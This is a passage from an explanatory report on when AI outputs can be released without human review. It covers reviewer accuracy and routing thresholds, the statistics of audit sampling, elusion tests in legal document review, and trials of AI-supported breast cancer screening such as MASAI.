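A separate checking model is more likely to notice something the first model missed. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends its answer step by step while a verifier looks for weaknesses and then accepts, challenges or rejects the answer. An organisation could release the accepted answers and send the others to a person. However, Ding's finding about shared errors is a reason for caution. A checker will be more useful if it has evidence the first model didn't use, such as the original records.

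### How much routing depends on the reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues show how sensitive the amount of review is to the quality of the reviewers. Their *READY or Not* framework looks for the routing rule that meets a reliability target at the lowest cost. It calculates reliability as

share released × accuracy of released outputs + share reviewed × accuracy after review

They tested it on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They assumed reviewers would correctly resolve 90% of the cases they received. With a target of 76%, reviewers would need to check 21% of cases for GPT-5.5, 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 68% for Kimi K2.7 Code.

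The researchers then tried a range of targets. With reviewers who were right 90% of the time, an average of 53% of cases needed review. With reviewers who were right 80% of the time, the average rose to 76%, although the AI systems' answers hadn't changed. With these less accurate reviewers, every case had to go to a person in nearly two-thirds of the combinations of system and target.

The share of cases that need review rises sharply when reviewers are less accurate, because each review adds less. Suppose released outputs are right 75% of the time and the target is 78%. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time raise accuracy by 15 percentage points on the cases they take over, so they need to see 20% of cases. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time raise it by only five points, so they need to see 60%. This example assumes that released outputs are equally accurate at every threshold. With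 a good score, they would become more accurate as the review share grew.

No clinician reviewed any cases in the study, so both percentages are assumptions. The researchers also applied the same percentage to every routing rule, although they acknowledge that a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases. An organisation that borrows an optimistic figure for its own reviewers could have them check far too few cases.

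### Where routing fails

Routing can't catch an error that receives a low risk score. In the running example, the 100 released errors are spread among 7,000 outputs that look equally safe. Some of these errors may be isolated slips, but others may come from a single mistake repeated with high confidence, such as applying an outdated dosing rule. If such mistakes left only half the errors in the riskiest 30% of outputs, about 378 wrong decisions would remain instead of 286. Finding them with a stricter threshold would require people to review many more outputs. A fixed rule that sends every prescription for the affected drug to a pharmacist would work better, but someone has to notice the problem first.

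A score can also become unreliable when the inputs change. Suppose a benefits office redesigns its application form and the AI starts reading monthly income as annual income. If the text is clear, the AI's confidence scores may stay high, and the share of outputs sent to reviewers may not change even though more errors are released. The statistical guarantee would also fail, because the old calibration set contains none of the new forms.

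Average figures can hide poor calibration in a particular group. Suppose an insurer releases letters that each have an estimated 2% chance of being wrong, and 2% of them are wrong. If nine-tenths of the letters are in English with an error rate of 1.2%, and the rest are in Punjabi with an error rate of 9.2%, the average is still 2% and the score looks perfectly calibrated. Yet the Punjabi letters are nearly eight times as likely to be wrong. Lonkar recommends reporting calibration separately for each type of document and each level of importance. The insurer could then set a stricter threshold for Punjabi letters or send all of them to a person until the AI improves.

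The score also has to apply to the decision that matters. An AI can be rightly confident that it has read every digit of an amount correctly and still put the amount in the wrong column. If the score covered only the reading of digits, that output would be released without review.

Routing changes which cases reviewers see, and this may change how well they work. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, a small minority of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods sent people about 10% of all the images, they sent between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images. That may be desirable if the rare cases are the dangerous ones, but it means reviewers see a higher share of rare cases than the full set contains.

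To test the effect of a skewed mix, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each were right 75% of the time on average. Those who saw nine of one kind for every one of the other were right about 65% of the time. They did worse on the common kind, the opposite of the rare-target effect in visual searches. The researchers suspect people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

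The participants weren't experts, saw no AI answers and received no feedback, so the size of the effect may be different for a doctor or claims officer. But a similar fall in the catch rate, from 60% to 50%, would make routing worse than full review in the running example. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) build changes in reviewers' performance into the routing rule itself. Pesenti and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of telling reviewers that the cases they receive may not be a typical mix.

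## How many checked cases justify dropping review

Before an organisation stops checking the outputs that a routing rule releases, it needs evidence that few of them are wrong. It can get this by having experts audit a sample of those outputs. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the sample size, and is simplest to calculate when they find no errors.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose experts check n outputs and all of them are correct. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

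(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless the sample is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | Upper bound if auditors catch every error | Upper bound if auditors catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
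| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.017% |

Lowering the upper limit on the error rate tenfold requires checking ten times as many cases. An insurer could check 300 letters in a week or two, but a hospital that wants to show that fatal dosing errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 prescriptions would have to check 30,000 prescriptions without finding one. Utah's thresholds for prescription renewals are 250 and 1,000 patients. If samples of those sizes contained no errors, they would support upper limits of about 1.2% and 0.3%.

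The upper bound is not an estimate of the error rate. An AI that never makes mistakes and one that is wrong once in 200 cases could both easily produce 300 cases without an error.

### Auditors who miss errors

If auditors catch only 60% of errors, a system that is wrong 1% of the time will appear wrong 0.6% of the time. The organisation therefore has to divide its upper bound on the observed error rate by 0.6. It would need 498 clean cases instead of 299 to support a claim that the true error rate is at most 1%.

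*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives this correction. It requires a catch rate that auditors are known to reach on every kind of case, but seeded errors give only an estimate of that rate. A catch rate measured at 60% on 100 seeded errors could really be 50%, and 300 clean cases would then show only that the error rate is at most 2%.

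In the running example, the routing rule released 7,000 outputs, and 100 of them (1.4%) were wrong. Auditors who catch every error would find about four in a sample of 300, with a 1.3% chance of finding none. If they caught only 60% of errors, that chance would be 8%.

False alarms cause the opposite problem of keeping a good system under review indefinitely, though they can't make a bad one look safe. If auditors wrongly object to 1% of correct outputs, they will report at least one error in 95% of samples of 300, even if the AI is perfect. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before counting it.

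### When auditors find errors

If 300 checked cases contain one error rather than none, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. With two errors it is 2.1%, and with four it is 3.0%. Each bound is the true error rate at which a sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing that few errors.

The organisation has to decide what error rate it can tolerate before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a manager who hoped for 1% and got a bound of 2.1% may decide that 2.1% is good enough. The organisation could use the break-even rate, below which review does more harm than good. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs, this rate is 1.6%, and 182 clean cases would support it. For cancer all-clears, where a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the rate is 0.08% and would take about 3,600 clean cases to support.

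Showing that a system's error rate is slightly below the break-even rate takes many more checked cases than showing that it is far below. In the running example, the released outputs have an error rate of 1.4%, just under break-even. Auditors would need to check about 21,000 cases, three times as many as the rule released, to have an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below break-even.

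Chatrath and colleagues set out a procedure for testing a routing rule. The organisation chooses the rule on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The rule passes only if the confidence bound meets the target, because the estimate alone could meet it by luck. If the rule fails, the organisation can't adjust it and try again on the same cases. Choosing among several rules also requires larger samples, since each has its own chance of passing by luck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that when ten rules are tested at once, each needs 528 error-free cases to support a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a rule tested alone.

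Reviewers' accuracy on the cases they still see also affects whether the whole arrangement meets its target. If nobody has measured that accuracy, Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest level at which the arrangement would still meet the target. The organisation can then check whether its reviewers are that accurate.

### Releasing a bad system or holding back a good one

Factories face a similar decision when they buy parts. In acceptance sampling, a buyer checks some parts from each delivery and accepts the delivery if no more than a set number are defective. The sampling plan determines how often the buyer accepts a bad delivery or rejects a good one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that an audit that allows no errors is a standard acceptance sampling plan.

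The table compares three plans for an organisation with a limit of 1%, assuming that auditors catch every error.

| Cases checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% of outputs are wrong | If 0.2% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 93% | 99% |

All three plans protect equally well against a system whose error rate is at the limit. But the smallest plan fails a system with an error rate of 0.2% almost half the time, because it allows no errors. Checking another 474 cases reduces that risk to 7%.

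An error rate of 0.2% is far below the break-even rate, so the reviewers in the running example would introduce more errors than they corrected, and holding back a system this good would not be the cautious choice.

Acceptance sampling supports continuing audits better than it supports a single test. A factory buyer using it tests each delivery, whereas an organisation that approves an AI system once may rely on it for years.

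### Checking the results along the way

Organisations usually look at the results before the sample is complete, and many retest a system that failed. Both practices make a bad system more likely to pass. If an organisation runs the 299-case test every month on new cases and stops reviewing the first time the system passes, a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 46% chance of passing within a year. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data come in will eventually get a false positive.

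Sequential tests allow any number of looks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. To apply it here, an organisation could compare an unacceptable error rate of 1% with a good one of 0.2%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each case:

- for a correct output, it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008;
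- for a wrong output, it multiplies the score by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

The test approves the system when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the chance that the test ever approves the system is at most 5%, no matter how often the score is checked.

A system with no errors passes after 373 cases, compared with 299 in the fixed test, so being able to look at the results during the test requires 74 extra checks. Each error adds about 200 cases. A system with an error rate of 0.2% would need about 620 cases on average but would almost certainly pass eventually. The fixed 299-case test would fail the same system 45% of the time.

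The organisation also needs a rule for when to stop testing a bad system. Clinical trials often have two stopping limits, one for concluding that a treatment works and another for concluding that it is unlikely to work. An organisation could similarly set a low score at which it ends the test and keeps full review.

### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

A simple random sample contains few cases of any rare kind. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 prescriptions are for drugs that are dangerous at the wrong dose. A random sample of 600 prescriptions would include about 60 of them, and even if all 60 were correct, the error rate for those drugs could be as high as 4.9%. If auditors instead check 300 prescriptions for those drugs and 300 others, finding no errors supports an error rate below 1% for the dangerous drugs.

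This is stratified sampling, and in this example it makes the overall figure less precise. If a random sample of 600 contains no errors, the hospital can conclude that the overall error rate is at most 0.5%. If the two samples of 300 contain no errors, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for combining groups gives a limit of 1.2%. The hospital has to decide whether it cares more about the error rate across all prescriptions or the rate among the dangerous ones.

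It also has to weight the results. If auditors find three errors among the 300 dangerous prescriptions and none among the 300 others they checked, the error rate in the sample is 0.5%. But dangerous prescriptions, which have an error rate of 1%, make up only a tenth of the total, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.1%.

### Adding machine labels to expert labels

Experts are expensive, so an organisation may want a second AI to check the outputs as well. The second AI will make mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few expert checks to correct for them. The estimated error rate is

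expert rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate elsewhere − machine rate in the sample)

where λ is a weight that reflects how useful the machine's labels are.

Suppose experts check a random 500 of the 10,000 outputs and find 25 wrong, or 5%. The second AI flags 6% of those 500 outputs but only 5% of the other 9,500. The sample seems to contain more bad outputs than the rest by chance, so the method lowers the estimate. With λ at 0.6, the estimate becomes 5% − 0.6 × (6% − 5%), or 4.4%.

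*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased even if the machine labels are biased, as long as λ is fixed. If the second AI flags too many outputs everywhere, the excess cancels out. With a suitable λ, the estimate is also at least as precise as one based on expert labels alone. If 20 of the second AI's 30 flags in the sample were right, the margin of error would fall from 1.9 percentage points to 1.4. Experts alone would need to check nearly 1,000 outputs to match that.

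The number of expert labels saved depends on how informative the second AI's labels are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the method needs as many expert labels as an ordinary sample when the AI's labels carry no information. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of expert labels further by sending experts more of the cases where the AI's labels are most uncertain, then reweighting the results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that the basic method also assumes that the outputs experts check come from the same distribution as the rest.

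Prediction-powered inference is less suited to very rare errors. If neither the experts nor the second AI finds an error in 300 outputs, the usual formula for the margin of error includes no uncertainty from that sample. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, and an organisation that finds no errors in its sample should use that bound instead.

### Legal document review

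Lawyers have more experience than most professions of certifying material that nobody has read. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents that respond to the other side's requests, which lawyers call responsive documents. For over a decade, software has helped them sort through large collections. To find out what it missed, they use an elusion test:

1. They take the pile of documents that the software rejected.
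2. They draw a random sample from it and read the sample.
3. They calculate the elusion rate, which is the share of the sample that is responsive.
4. They multiply this by the size of the pile to estimate how many responsive documents they missed.

A recent comparison shows that a low elusion rate can hide many misses. The US law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, a generative AI tool made the decisions. In the other, older machine-learning software selected documents for a team of human reviewers. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team had 24 members. A senior expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive.

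The results appear in a reanalysis, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026). The counts in the table follow from the recall and precision it reports. Recall is the share of responsive documents that a review finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive.

| In the expert's sample of 1,000 | Generative AI | Older software and human reviewers |
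|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Documents discarded | 776 | 880 |
| Elusion rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |

The human team missed more than a third of the responsive documents, even though its elusion rate was only 3%, compared with 1.2% for the AI. Across the whole collection, the team missed about 1,170 responsive documents and the AI missed about 405.

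The elusion rate was low because responsive documents were rare. They made up 7.3% of the sample, so a reviewer who discarded everything would have had an elusion rate of 7.3%. In a collection where 1% of documents are responsive, discarding everything would give an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero. Similarly, an AI that screens patients for a rare disease could have a low elusion rate even if it missed every case.

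To calculate recall, lawyers also need to know how many responsive documents they found. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors check 300 of the discarded sentences and find nothing relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences were missed. They then check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the software found at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall could therefore be as low as 85%, even with a clean elusion sample.

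#### Who decides what counts as a miss

Cormack and Grossman argue that Redgrave's comparison of generative AI with older software was uneven. Redgrave counted a document as found by the older software only if the software selected it and a human reviewer then marked it responsive, but counted the generative AI's selections without that review. When Cormack and Grossman left out the human review for both, recall was 88% for the generative AI and 97% for the older software. When they included it for both, recall was 60% and 64%, respectively.

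So the lower recall came mainly from the human reviewers, who rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. Removing them would have had a drawback, though, because the older software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for them to read. Cormack and Grossman also found that their own much cheaper method, trained on 2,000 of the human reviewers' decisions, performed about as well as the generative AI. These results come from one case with one review team and one set of AI instructions.

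The expert can also be wrong. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies of agreement between reviews, calculated as the number of documents marked responsive in both reviews divided by the number marked responsive in at least one. Agreement was only 16% to 35% for pairs of professional reviewers, and 60% to 81% for one expert judging the same documents at different times. When experts disagree this much, an elusion rate partly depends on who read the sample.

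#### What courts have accepted

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, LinkedIn used generative AI to make the final decisions on which documents were responsive, while people checked samples of each type of decision. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the plaintiffs nor the court objected to this. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, which estimate the share of documents marked non-responsive that were actually responsive, but the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents LinkedIn handed over.

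The plaintiffs see only the documents that LinkedIn selected, so they can't tell how many responsive ones it left out. Two days later, another judge in the same district allowed more access to rejected documents in *FTC v. Uber*, where Uber had to produce a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive.

LinkedIn had also used 25 search terms to narrow the collection before the AI reviewed it. An elusion test on the documents the AI rejected would miss any relevant ones that the search terms had removed. To estimate how many relevant documents the whole process missed, the sample has to include both the documents the AI rejected and those the search terms removed.

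In *James v. Cerebras*, the two sides agreed on much stricter rules, which the court approved in July 2026. Twigger, who hosts a podcast on such rulings, called the agreement the first of its kind that she had seen. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that each side must disclose its AI instructions and test a sample of rejected documents large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, should not exceed 3%.

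The usual formula for such a margin, which assumes the least favourable error rate, gives a sample of about 2,400 documents. If 3% of those were responsive, the true rate would probably be between 2.3% and 3.7%, so a result at the limit would not show whether the review met the limit. Redgrave's human team had an elusion rate just under 3% but a recall of 64%. A limit on elusion therefore needs either a minimum recall alongside it or an adjustment for how rare responsive documents are.

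### What sampling cannot settle

A bound from a random sample, like the guarantee for a routing threshold, covers only the kind of cases the sample was drawn from. Even among those cases, the sample can miss a small group. If 0.5% of patients have a rare kidney condition, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The AI could be wrong about all of these patients and still have an overall error rate well under 1%.

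Auditors can look for groups of cases where the AI performs badly by deliberately choosing cases where they expect it to fail. Zhou and colleagues developed sequential tests for this kind of search, which sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. Finding no weak group is reassuring only if the search was good enough to detect one. Auditors also still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the cases in a targeted search aren't representative.

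The bounds also assume that each case is separate evidence. Chatrath and colleagues warn that repeated runs on the same case don't count as new cases, and that cases from the same patient, customer or site need to be analysed together. Suppose 300 prescriptions come from 60 patients, and the AI reads each patient's allergy record either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. A sample with no errors then supports only the claim that the AI misreads fewer than 4.9% of patients' records.

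Some failures affect every case on the same day, for example when a hospital loads an outdated list of drug doses. If auditors check 30 cases a day for ten days, they have 300 cases but only ten days on which such a failure could have appeared. Applied to days, the zero-error formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of days with such a failure. Checking one case a day for 300 days would reduce this bound to 1%, provided the failure affects every case that day and auditors notice it.

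A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted research reviews, calls for repeating a benchmark test whenever the model, the instructions, the selection criteria or the collection of documents changes. A team that uses the errors from one audit to improve its system also needs new cases for the next audit. The improved system may do well on the old cases only because the team designed it around them.

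An organisation can retest with fewer expert checks by running the old and new versions of the AI on the same random sample of recent cases. If their answers differ in 150 of 10,000 cases, experts need to check only those 150 to learn how the error rate has changed in the sample, because the two versions are either both right or both wrong in the rest. This works for diagnosis codes and payment amounts, but not for letters, because the two versions will almost never produce the same wording.

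## Medical screening programmes that removed human readings

An audit sample measures an AI system against the opinions of experts, who can be wrong. Cancer screening allows a stricter test, because a tumour that everyone overlooks on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) usually keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers can then count missed cancers without relying on anyone's reading of the image.

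European breast screening programmes also do a lot of review that could be removed, since two radiologists normally read each mammogram and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

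### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure for the AI group:

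1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks that showed suspicious areas, after first reading the image without them.
4. They cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

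The software failed to produce a score in 0.7% of cases, and those mammograms went through ordinary double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, and nearly all the rest had one reader instead of two. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the women's interval cancers over the next two years. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one.

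| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. It also had higher sensitivity (the share of all the cancers in the table that screening found), and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.031). Specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) was the same in both groups.

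Lång and colleagues had also decided in advance that they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as three cancers per 1,000 women. Ordinary screening in the area found about five. After 80,000 women had joined, the AI group's rate was 6.1, so the trial continued.

### Did interval cancers fall?

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both call this a 12% reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

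The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was just below that margin. The trial did not show that interval cancers fell, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the 12% difference as non-significant.

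The result was close to the limit. By the usual formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 1.33. With so few interval cancers, even a trial of 106,000 women could pass only if the AI group did somewhat better than the control group.

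Lång and colleagues set the 20% margin by judgement, weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. In a group of 53,000 women, it would allow about 19 extra interval cancers. A programme with plenty of radiologists might not accept that increase in exchange for 48,000 fewer readings.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, and even the largest difference could be due to chance.

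The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence, but it doesn't prove all the extra cancers were worth finding. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups' underlying risk about equal. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest are probably cancers that would have been found at the next screening round or later, or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding a harmless cancer leads to needless treatment, but it raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

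Hernström and colleagues looked for signs of this problem, known as overdiagnosis. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the AI group had no more of the least aggressive grade, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the comparison group. About half of the extra cancers confined to the ducts were of the most aggressive grade. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the comparison group. Later screening rounds will help to settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group next time if the extra ones were real and caught early.

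### Two changes at once

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial tested removing a second reading while giving the remaining reader help that readers in the control group didn't have.

The trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. Based on the earlier analysis, removing the second reader should have reduced detection by up to 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group instead found 1.4 more per 1,000, so the scores and marks probably more than made up for the loss. No group had two readers with AI support, and such a group might have found even more cancers. The trial also had no group with a single reader and no AI, so a hospital that cut the second reading without giving the first reader AI support could not rely on MASAI's results.

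The AI support may also have influenced the radiologists in ways the design intended. Lång and colleagues expected readers to be more alert when the score was high and to raise fewer false alarms when it was low. In the experiments on rare targets, people who expected to find little also missed more. The trial's researchers argue that harmful automation bias did not appear, because false alarms did not increase. This is good evidence about high scores but weaker evidence about low ones, which could lead a reader to relax and miss a cancer. The interval cancers are a better check for such misses, but they rule out only a large overall increase.

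Radiologists often overruled the AI. In the interim analysis, the software flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women and raised total recalls in the AI group by 35%. Some of the 301 may have had cancers that appeared later, but the radiologists clearly prevented many needless tests.

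They contributed much less where the score was low. The table uses the interim results and Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. It leaves out readings at meetings.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Readings for each cancer | Radiologist time for each cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | about 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
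| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 28 | about half an hour |

The 23% of mammograms that the software ranked riskiest contained 97.5% of the cancers that screening found. This ranking was much better than the routing rule's in the running example, where the riskiest 30% of outputs contained 80% of the errors.

### AI as one of two readers

Another way to halve the reading is to let the AI replace one radiologist on every mammogram. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested this while keeping both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI assessed the same images. A mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have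 found.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The interval for detection in MASAI was much wider (1.09 to 1.51), although MASAI was nearly twice as large. ScreenTrustCAD compared readers on the same women, so differences between groups of women could not affect the result.

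In this design, radiologists know that a colleague will also read the image, so they may behave differently than they would as the only human reader. The comparison also counts only the cancers that the programme found because of at least one of the three readers, so it can't measure how many all three missed.

The meetings may have added errors too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's mistaken flags and too rarely with its correct ones. If so, replacing a reader with AI shifts part of the problem to the people who settle disagreements, and a programme also needs to measure their catch rate and false override rate.

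Germany's PRAIM study, sometimes cited alongside these two, kept both human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose to use AI software. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they had cleared one it rated highly suspicious. Among 463,094 women, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Because the researchers did not assign women at random, the groups may have differed in other ways. PRAIM supports giving radiologists this kind of help, but it provides little evidence about how a programme would do with fewer of them.

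Denmark's programme reduced human reading by about a third. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the change and that false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. This comparison was also not randomised. Still, Denmark's results are consistent with MASAI's, and both kept people involved in reading.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK study, compared Google's mammography AI with individual human readers on 115,973 past mammograms, using a longer follow-up that counted cancers diagnosed over 39 months. The first reader had caught 43.7% of these cancers, and the AI caught 54.1%. The AI would also have flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

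The British reader's sensitivity of 43.7% is not directly comparable with the 73.8% for double reading in Sweden. The first figure is for one reader and the second for a pair. Sensitivity figures are also comparable only if the studies had equally long follow-up, because a longer follow-up counts more cancers that were small or absent at the time of the scan.

In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new mammograms differed from the old ones, and the researchers had to reset the software's threshold.

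England began a much larger randomised trial, EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each woman's mammograms will go either to two experts without AI or to at least one expert who uses it, so an expert will still read every mammogram.

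### Mammograms that nobody reads

In the MASAI trial, leaving the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have cut readings by about 81% compared with the control group, instead of the actual 44%. It would also have missed the six cancers that radiologists found in those mammograms, or 2.5% of the total.

Unlike most figures for missed cancers, that estimate leaves out low-scoring cancers that a radiologist would also have missed. Leaving those images unread makes no difference to the women, so the six cancers are a fair first estimate of the harm from removing human readings. The estimate may be too low, because the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked less carefully as a result.

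Reading these mammograms would also cause false alarms. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, radiologists recalled about 1.1% of those without a detected cancer. At that rate, reading the low-score group would lead to about 335 needless recalls, or 56 for each cancer found. Reading them would do more harm than good if a missed cancer were 20 times as bad as a needless recall, as in the earlier example, but more good than harm if it were 100 times as bad, though finding each cancer would still take 100 hours. Radiologists would probably raise fewer false alarms among the lowest scores, which would strengthen the case for reading them.

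About a quarter of the recalls in the single-reading group were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that left their mammograms unread would need another way to act on those reports.

Estimates based on past images have become more favourable. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) calculated that leaving 47% of mammograms unread would miss 7% of the cancers that radiologists could otherwise find, while leaving 17% unread would miss 1%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a recent Norwegian analysis of 30,724 three-dimensional breast scans, which suggests that AI could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

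A Spanish team tested the idea prospectively. It treated mammograms that Transpara rated low risk as normal, without a radiologist's reading, and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, which works out to about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

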